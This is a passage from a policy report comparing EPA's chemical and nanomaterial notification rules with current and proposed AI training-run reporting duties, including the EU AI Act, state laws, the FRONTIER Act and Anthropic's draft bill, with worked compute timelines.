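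Politics also helped the nanomaterial rule survive. It now brings in only one or two new notifications a year, so most companies have little reason to spend money fighting it. The AI order was far more prominent, and Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal it. The survival of EPA's rule therefore shows that a finished regulation is hard to repeal, but not that successive administrations found it valuable.

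Even a final BIS rule would have had a weaker legal basis than EPA's. Section 8(a) of TSCA has no expiry date, but most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four permanent sections, which do not include the one that lets the government demand reports. Most of the Act's powers expired on 30 September 2025, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* reported, though Congress later revived them. A reporting rule that survived the change of president could have lost its legal basis eight months later.

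Congress has since renewed the Act only for short periods. In September 2026 Trump said the government could use it against threats from AI, but it was due to expire again in December (Phillips 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would extend the Act to September 2031.

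## Notification duties in current AI laws and bills

Since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, legislators have written several new reporting duties for AI developers, but most concern finished models rather than training runs. The European Union's AI Act is the exception, as it can require a developer to notify officials before training begins. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish safety information and report incidents. The main bill in Congress would impose similar duties and also let the government stop a model in an emergency.

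### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most capable models available. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met".

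Those last words can make the duty apply before training starts. A developer has to reserve computing power well ahead, so it usually knows that a large run will pass 10^25 operations. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission tells developers to estimate the total number of operations, including those in later stages of training, before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to report it.

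A developer that settles on 1 March on a design needing 3 × 10^25 operations, and plans to start training on 1 June, must notify the Commission by 15 March, 11 weeks before the run. If it starts training on 8 March instead, the deadline is still 15 March, a week into the run. EPA's nanomaterial rule has a similar gap, because a company that decides late to produce a new form has 30 days to report it. Both deadlines depend on what a company knew or intended, which outsiders cannot easily check. The Commission's guidelines help by setting a definite point at which developers are expected to estimate their training compute.

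The notice can be short. It must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition, which may be little more than the estimate of training compute. Article 52 does not require the developer to say where it will train the model or how it will protect the parameters from theft. The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Act also requires developers of these models to assess their risks and report serious incidents, so officials learn more later. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to send the Commission a report on each model's risks by the time they release the model.

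A developer that has notified the Commission does not need its approval to train or release the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it discovers a model that nobody reported, it can add the model to the systemic-risk group. It must also publish a list of the models in that group, whereas EPA declined to publish an inventory of the nanomaterials reported to it.

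The European Commission has power only over the EU market, so it could not halt a training run in Texas. The EU AI Act covers models that developers place on that market, so a company that intends to keep a model entirely for its own use may not have to notify anyone.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law does not require them to tell the state about the training run. They must publish a report on their website by the time they release the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

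These larger developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and manage such risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around these frameworks and lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among its examples. However, a framework covers a company's general methods and may not disclose that a new training run has begun.

California comes closest to requiring early notice. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state could therefore learn about a model before its release, though not before its training. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

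New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Registration identifies the company but not its training runs. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

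None of the three states requires notice before training, and none makes a developer wait for an official's answer before release. The state requirements have an advantage over the nanomaterial rule because much of the information is public, so customers, journalists and investors can respond to it, as they did to the Toxics Release Inventory.

### Registration under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the main federal proposal. Republican Jay Obernolte, who had questioned Raimondo about Biden's order, introduced it on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan had backed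 an earlier draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The bill has three tiers. The lowest includes any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the earlier draft had a revenue threshold for all frontier developers. The bill removed it from the lowest tier, so a developer with no revenue can still have duties.

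Under one provision, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models, data centres or training start dates. The company renews it each year, or sooner if those details change or a model changes hands. A developer could therefore start several training runs between renewals without telling Commerce about any of them.

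Commerce might not hear of a company until three months into its first frontier training run. A company cannot be a large frontier developer until it has started to train a frontier model, and it then has at least 90 days to register. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of the $333 million a year that a company in this tier must spend on AI, on average, to qualify as large.

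Still, officials could use a list of frontier developers to find whom to call in an emergency, and Commerce would have to publish most of it. EPA never had such a list for nanomaterials.

The bill's other reports resemble California's. A developer would have to publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its release, so the report need not come before the release. Large developers would send Commerce a summary of the risks of internal use every three months. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, such as theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over it.

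The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about a model's training, if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. That would seem to rule out a state law requiring notice before training, although the bill does not itself require such notice. The earlier draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. The bill's restriction on states covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

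### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must hire an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator reports to the developer and Commerce at the same time, at least every six months, on whether the developer is keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It can also recommend corrections, and the developer then has 14 days to describe its response. The bill does not require an evaluation before each release, and the evaluator cannot block a release.

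The Secretary can then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can do this only if there is an imminent risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This power is broader than the European Commission's because it applies to training and to models that a developer never sells.

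The Secretary would normally first issue a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue the order without doing so. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on day 10, the decision is due by day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

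If the Secretary is late, the developer usually benefits. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is still in effect and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the case. If the Secretary takes 50 days, the restriction ends on day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. The exception is the 14-day deadline for answering a developer's request to lift an order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the order does not end automatically.

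Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could train and release a model unless the Secretary intervened. In new-chemical review, by contrast, a company must wait for EPA's decision, even if it is late. The bill is closer to the chemical rules before 2016, which let a company proceed if EPA did not act, though only after a 90-day wait. The bill would avoid a queue like EPA's, but officials would have to recognise a dangerous model in time to intervene.

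That may be hard without notice of training runs. Only the evaluators of very large developers must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. For other companies, Commerce would depend mostly on incident reports, published documents and, for large developers, the quarterly summaries. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone makes available or uses in commerce, so a developer could argue that a half-trained model does not qualify. A court might well reject that argument because the bill expressly gives the Secretary power over development, but Congress could prevent the dispute by mentioning models in training.

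Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds, and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could spend up to ten years in prison.

### Government testing before release

Two Senate bills would give officials access to a finished model before the public has it. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and make participation mandatory for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold is 10^26 operations, and a developer that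 releases a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill bans developers from releasing models if they refuse to take part or withhold information the department requests. It does not expressly require a model to pass the tests before release, so a developer that had handed over everything requested would seem free to release a model with poor results or unfinished tests. In practice, the department could probably delay a release by asking for more information, and the bill sets no time limit on these requests.

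The Secure AI Act (S. 5061) would give the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, access to a model 21 days before its release. A company could plan around this fixed period more easily than around an open-ended review. But three weeks is a short time to run tests, interpret the results and let the developer fix any problems they reveal. TSCA allows EPA 90 days to review a new chemical, more than four times as long, and EPA usually misses that deadline.

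President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), sets up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies before release. Roll Call also describes the framework as voluntary. A developer that declines to take part breaks no law, and the framework does not require anyone to notify the government of a training run.

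EPA's voluntary reporting programme for nanomaterials missed most of the market, but it had to find and persuade many firms. There are few frontier AI developers, and officials know who most of them are, so participation could be much higher. Hardly any companies in EPA's programme volunteered for new tests, which is a more relevant warning for AI. A developer may be least willing to share a model for testing when it expects the results to delay a profitable release.

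### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that recommended a public report whenever a developer releases a covered model, and a broader risk report at least every six months. According to Quartz (2026), it also called on Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

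*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The draft would cover a developer as soon as it starts training. But the main duties Rijo lists are publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and paying outside experts to evaluate models every 180 days, none of which involves giving notice before training.

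As in the FRONTIER Act, the evaluators could not block a release. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to suspend the model, initially for 45 days. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). It would also have to weigh the harm of a suspension to the developer, its users and the public. If Commerce failed to act or the court was slow, the model would stay available. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the model first and hear the developer's objections afterwards.

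Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. A judge might consider it anyway, since that danger would be the reason for the case, but the omission favours the developer. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make a court order against a model harder to get than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

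Critics also objected to how the draft treats evaluators, who would register with Commerce but would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would license evaluators and could revoke a licence for failures such as a misleading plan or loss of independence. Hashim preferred that bill overall, but thought Anthropic's draft was better on developers' security and on the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

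Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. Anthropic wanted judges to be able to respond quickly to urgent dangers, which Cimino compared to how the law already handles pressing workplace and chemical hazards.

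The comparison with chemicals is accurate but incomplete. Section 7 of TSCA lets EPA go to federal court over an imminently hazardous chemical, including one already on the market. But EPA reviews new chemicals before they reach the market, so an emergency lawsuit over one is a backup. Under Anthropic's draft, a new AI model would reach the market without any government review, so the government would have to rely more on the court.

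Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison for a different reason. In Mowshowitz's view, chemical and workplace accidents are ordinary dangers whose harms a judge can weigh against the benefits, while a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it later, and wrote that it already did so in practice, though in a "terrible ad hoc fashion".

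Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse, since Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it earlier in the year. But even without a judge's prior approval, the FRONTIER Act guards against abuse by requiring the Secretary to give reasons, hold a hearing on request, bear the burden of proof and lift an order once the danger has passed. These protections address much of the concern without leaving a dangerous model in use during a legal dispute. They are weakest during the first 45 days, when the official who issued the order also decides the developer's challenge to it.

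After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise the draft's restrictions on state laws and said the company was open to discussing the test for blocking a model.

### The duties side by side

Of the laws and proposals in this table, only the EU's can require notice of a particular training run before it starts.

| Law or proposal | What triggers notice | When it is due | Who receives what | What the recipient can do |
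|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk condition; presumed above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of meeting it or knowing it will | European Commission: evidence that the model meets the condition | Test the model; restrict or recall it in the EU; fine the developer |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Release of a model above 10^26; internal use by large developers | By release; every three months | Public: model report. Emergency office: summary of internal risks | Fine the developer |
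| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Being a large developer; safety incidents | Registration now open; 72 hours for incidents | State: company details and incident reports | Fine the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California; yearly audits from 2028 | Similar to California, plus audits | Fine the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Being a large developer; release of a model above 10^26 | At least 90 days to register after qualifying; model report by release | Commerce: company details. Public: model report | Suspend training, release or internal use in an emergency |
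| S. 2938 (Senate bill) | Planned release of a model above 10^26 | Before release | Energy Department: model and related information | Test the model; release is illegal if the developer does not take part |
| S. 5061 (Senate bill) | Planned release | 21 days before release | National Security Agency: access to the model | Examine the model |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Covered model above 10^25; safety incidents | Evaluation every 180 days; incidents within days | Commerce: incident reports and warnings of imminent risk | Ask a court to suspend the model |
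| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Developer's choice | Before release | Federal agencies: whatever the developer agrees to share | Advise the developer |

### Prospects in Congress

Interest in the FRONTIER Act grew over the summer of 2026. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic cosponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new wording on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

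In mid-September, however, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

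The dispute over state laws will probably return in the new Congress. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress are reluctant to support a federal law that does not limit state regulation. But the New York and Illinois laws will already be in effect by then, so a federal bill like the FRONTIER Act would have to replace duties that developers are already carrying out.

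## How a chemical-style notice would work for a training run

A legislature that wanted notice before training could borrow three things from EPA's nanomaterial rule: the test for when a company must report, the contents of the report, and what officials do with it. Most of this would work well for training runs, but the deadlines would need more adapting because a large run can now finish in less time than EPA gives some companies to file.

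### The trigger

The nanomaterial rule considers particle size and whether a company intends to produce the material. The equivalents for a training run would be the amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations, and a plan to start the run. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included both criteria.

Compute is easier to establish in advance than particle size, which a manufacturer may never have measured. A developer has to estimate compute to work out how many chips it needs and for how long. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* counts it as an advantage of compute thresholds that developers can predict whether a law will cover a model. Compute only roughly predicts what a model will be able to do, but it is a workable trigger for a notice.

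Intention is harder to prove. EPA looks for concrete steps, such as signing a supply contract. The AI equivalent might be reserving chips, approving a budget or settling the model's size and the amount of data. Reserving chips proves little by itself, because a company can use them for many purposes. A law could instead treat a developer as planning a run once it has both access to the hardware and a design that would exceed the threshold.

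The estimate has to include the later stages of training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection's Beam model uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time, and its first stage of training covered 23.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, using 10,500 chips. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second, this stage took about 10^25 operations, three times as many as the first. The true figure may be much lower, since chips often run slowly while a model is generating its practice answers. A law would also have to specify whether that work counts. But a developer that estimated only the first stage could report a figure far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 when the whole training run had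 passed it.

A rule also has to define what counts as a new run, just as EPA had to for new forms of a nanomaterial. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) suggests a test for finished models. A developer would file a full new entry if a version exceeded the most capable one in its family by, for example, 20% in size, compute or training data. For smaller changes, it would report only the new version's name. The same test could exempt minor retraining from a fresh notice. Officials should compare each run with the last one that the developer fully reported. Otherwise, a series of 15% increases would never trigger another full report.

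### What a developer knows before training

Much of EPA's form has a counterpart in AI, though a developer can fill in some parts only with estimates.

| Nanomaterial report | Notice of a training run | What the developer knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, size and shape | Model design and number of parameters | The plan, which may change |
| Expected production volume | Training compute, including later stages | An estimate |
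| Manufacturing process | Types of data, training methods and goals | Most of it |
| Workplaces, releases and controls | Data centre, chips and protection against theft | Nearly all of it |
| Uses | Planned release and internal use | Only intentions |
| Existing health and environmental data | Tests of earlier models; tests planned for this one | Nothing about the new model's actual abilities |

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar list. Developers would tell governments about their "current and upcoming training runs", including the model's design, compute, data and training goals. The paper's cybersecurity examples add hardware, software components and data centre locations, and its biosecurity examples add a list of all biology-related training data. Only governments would receive these details. Other participating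 developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, but not commercial secrets. The proposal does not specify when developers would report.

Even the estimate of compute in a notice would be useful, because officials would not have to guess the figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, sometimes has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores because the developer has published too little.

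The comparison in the last row of the table is the weakest. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a frontier model's abilities are hard to predict before development and may not be apparent immediately afterwards. Before training, every AI developer would be like a manufacturer with no toxicity data to report. The best substitutes are results from smaller or earlier models and a plan for testing the new one. In the plan, the developer could list which tests it will run, when during training it will run them, and what results would make it stop.

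Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing rigorously, much as EPA's rule gives manufacturers a reason not to measure their particles. Asking for the test plan in advance would help, since officials could question a plan with too little testing before the run began. They would need to ask precise questions to get useful answers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, argues that reporting duties should probably be quite specific and that regulators can specify them.

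### A 145-day run

The timing of a notice matters most for what officials can do with it. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in its published summary. Suppose the developer uses 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 achieved only 38–43% of the peak, so 4 × 10^14 per chip is reasonable. The cluster then performs

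100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day,

and the run takes about 145 days. If it starts on 1 June, it passes 10^25 operations on 3 June and 10^26 on 29 June, and ends on 23 October.

Under EPA's deadline of 135 days before the start, the developer would have to file the notice by 17 January. Officials would have more than four months to ask about the plan and nine months to prepare for the finished model. The developer could still choose a more secure data centre or remove hazardous data.

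If the notice were due two weeks after the run crossed a threshold, it would arrive on 17 June for 10^25 or 13 July for 10^26. The run would be 12% or 30% complete. Officials could still ask for tests of the partly trained model, but the developer would already have committed itself to the site, the design and much of the data. (The EU's two weeks can start earlier, when the developer learns that it will cross the threshold.)

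A notice required before release would come much later. Suppose the developer tests the finished model for 60 days and must notify officials 21 days before releasing it. The notice would be due on 1 December, six months after training began and 39 days after the model was finished. The developer might have been using the model internally for all of those 39 days.

### Faster clusters

With 500,000 of the same chips, the run would take 29 days. It would pass 10^25 operations within 14 hours and 10^26 on the sixth day. A 90-day review that began on the first day of training would end two months after the run did.

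Copying the 30 days that EPA allows for reporting late decisions would be even worse. A developer that decided on 1 June to start training that day could finish on 29 June, report on 1 July, and still comply. This gap is a minor flaw for nanomaterials, because a company usually goes on producing them for years, but it could defeat the purpose of a rule for AI training runs.

Both clusters resemble real ones. Epoch AI measures data centres in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip. The largest site had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 490,000 in February 2026, doubling every seven months. The largest site now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000, according to Epoch AI's data. The table shows the same run on all three clusters, assuming that each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

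| | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,475,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run passes 10^25 | Day 3 | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| Run passes 10^26 | Day 29 | Day 6 | Day 2 |
| Run ends | Day 145 | Day 29 | Day 10 |
| Notice two weeks after 10^25 | 12% complete | 50% complete | 4 days after the end |
| Notice two weeks after 10^26 | 30% complete | 68% complete | 6 days after the end |
| End of a 90-day review begun on day 1 | 62% complete | 61 days after the end | 80 days after the end |

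The ten-day figure is probably too low for a real run at Colossus 2. Developers often get a smaller share of peak speed from newer chips, and Reflection reported 18–21% in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had about 440,000 of Nvidia's newer chips in August 2026. If each has a peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second, the run would take 28 to 32 days on all of them at Reflection's rate. Three companies also share the site, so a single run is unlikely to use all of it.

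The largest runs are also growing. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training the biggest models of 2026 takes about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which would take 75 days on the 500,000-chip cluster. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, though it expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic. Developers also need chips for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and that in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

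The largest runs will therefore probably still take months. The shortest runs covered will be those just above a legal threshold, and they can still produce highly capable models. A run of 10^26 operations takes six days on 500,000 chips, so a deadline two weeks after crossing that threshold would come too late to affect it.

A deadline set a certain number of days before training starts works however fast the developer moves, provided that the developer cannot start before filing. EPA based its 135 days on how far ahead chemical companies filed their notices, so the figure has no special merit for AI. A developer may reserve a cluster a year ahead but settle the design only weeks before training. The law could require a brief notice when the developer commits the hardware and a full notice 30 days before the start. Officials would get an early warning, and the developer would not have to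 report details it had not yet settled.

### Notice only

In the simplest design, the developer files its notice, waits the 30 days and can then start training, even if officials haven't replied. The wait gives officials time to read the notice and, if they choose, ask questions or refer a concern to an agency with other powers, but they don't have to reach a decision.

The law should say that the government's silence after receiving a notice does not mean approval. Otherwise a developer might later argue in court that the government knew of its plans and didn't object.

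This design needs few staff. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is very roughly 50 new models a year. If each took an analyst two weeks, two or three analysts could handle them all. The projection leaves out models that aren't publicly announced and includes foreign ones, so the number of American filings could be higher or lower.

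Kolt and colleagues say that before a government body receives such reports, it should be able to protect sensitive information, have the technical skill to understand it, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent. Reports can go unused without enough follow-up, and EPA has given no example of acting on one from its nanomaterial programme. A law could reduce that risk by requiring a named official to read each notice and record within 30 days whether it raised a concern. It could also require the developer to report the actual compute and test results when the run ends, so that officials could compare them with the plan.

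### Notice with review

The stricter design would follow new-chemical review. The developer could not start the run until officials made a finding, which could clear the run, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. A legislature could instead choose TSCA's default from before 2016, which let a company proceed if officials did not respond in time.

TSCA requires the government to restrict a chemical when it lacks information about it. An exact copy of the law for AI would put nearly every frontier training run under an order restricting it, because officials would have too little information about the model before training.

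That might be acceptable if the orders worked in stages. For example, officials could let a developer train a model up to 10^26 operations and continue only after testing the partly trained model for specified dangers. They could also set conditions on security or internal use. These orders would resemble EPA's consent orders. The first check would come after 29 days on the 100,000-chip cluster but might come after two days on Colossus 2, so the developer and officials would have to agree on the tests beforehand.

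*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further by requiring governments to report every run above a set size to an international body before it starts, and inspectors to approve it in writing. The body could approve a set of small changes in advance, which matters because developers often adjust a run while it is under way. It could also pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and the treaty would ban the largest runs. The draft shows in detail how a review could work, but it aims to prevent a technology, whereas EPA's review usually ends with a company going ahead.

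A review would not delay a run if the developer filed 135 days before its planned start and officials took 90 days. But EPA has taken more than 180 days for most of its new-chemical reviews, and at that pace the run would start more than 45 days late. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, which implies that it more than doubles in 180 days. If a developer waited that long, its planned model could be well behind its competitors'.

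A 90-day wait would also be expensive if the hardware sat idle. Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by August 2026. Spread over an assumed life of five years, that is about $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 90 days. The loss would be much smaller than that because the owner would use most of the chips for experiments or customers during the wait.

Reviewing training runs would require far more staff than just receiving notices. If five specialists spent 90 days on each of 50 runs a year, the agency would need about 70 specialists. That estimate is rough, but an agency that opened with ten would soon have a queue like EPA's, and under this design every developer in it would have to wait.

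### Starting with notice and adding review later

A government could move to the stricter design in stages. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a path that begins with companies notifying the government of planned frontier runs. As models became more capable, regulators could ask for a risk assessment before each run, perhaps in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Builders and operators of nuclear plants have to produce similar documents. Eventually, some runs might need advance approval, as rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments do.

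Belfield argued for acting before training mainly because people often discover a model's abilities only once it exists, when it could already cause harm or be stolen. Until recently, governments learned of new models when companies announced them or chose to give notice. Belfield also thought the burden would be small, because only a few companies could carry out frontier runs and they already assess the risks when planning them. The small burden is a good argument for requiring notice and the sharing of existing assessments, but a weaker one for prior approval, where the main burden is the wait.

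Belfield suggested giving auditors anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres to help them detect unreported runs. One method would be to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Governments could also deny large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refused to take part. EPA has no comparable tools for nanomaterials, because manufacturers need no single scarce ingredient that the agency could track. The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing huge concentrations of chips, and Belfield accepted that it would be much less compelling if they did not.

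*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives another reason for advance filing. If some research is illegal, registering plans beforehand helps honest researchers avoid breaking the law by accident. It also leaves dishonest researchers with fewer excuses, because anyone caught doing unregistered work has plainly evaded the system. The paper suggests automating the first check to make it faster than the reviews medical researchers go through, but acknowledges that it is hard to predict where a line of research will lead.

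### Registering finished models

McKernon and colleagues want governments to keep a register of frontier models, but would require developers to file only before public release. Each entry would cover the developer and the model's size, design, compute, data, security and test results. Developers would check the entry twice a year. They would not need a licence, because McKernon and colleagues consider AI safety standards too immature to enforce.

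The proposal gives two reasons for waiting until release. Early information is less reliable, since a developer cannot yet report a model's abilities or the compute used in later stages. Early filing would also create paperwork for the many experimental models that companies never release. Both reasons have merit, but a short notice limited to runs above 10^26 operations would avoid most of the paperwork, and officials could treat its figures as estimates.

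McKernon and colleagues also concede that a model can do harm before release, if it is stolen or if its developers lose control of it during testing. They observe that American regulators register drugs before clinical trials, pesticides before manufacture and nuclear plants from the design stage, all before the product can harm the public. In the long term, they think governments should have similar insight into AI development, though this would require more staff and more cooperation from companies.

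The two approaches fit together, since a notice before training could open an entry in the register, and the developer could complete that entry before release. Enforcement would have to differ, however, because the proposal relies mainly on business customers, who would have to check that a model was on the register before using it. That gives a developer a strong reason to register a product, but none to report a model it intends to keep for itself. For those models, the government would need fines and some way to detect large training runs.

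### Regulating the developer instead

A more basic objection is that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies rather than to training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

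They compare AI with banking, where the danger from one product depends on how the whole firm behaves. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Neither failure is a property of a particular model. Several models can also be more dangerous together than separately, for example when a capable general model is used with a weaker one that contains information about biological weapons. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can sensibly assess it as a product.

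They also argue that a threshold based on a company's spending would be more practical. Lawmakers writing a rule based on compute must decide whether to count failed runs or the generation of artificial training data, and states may decide differently. If the rule is based on models, lawmakers must also decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers would not have to revise a spending threshold as often. A high threshold would also spare start-ups.

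Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach might then be inadequate on its own, but maintain that the leading developers would still need special rules.

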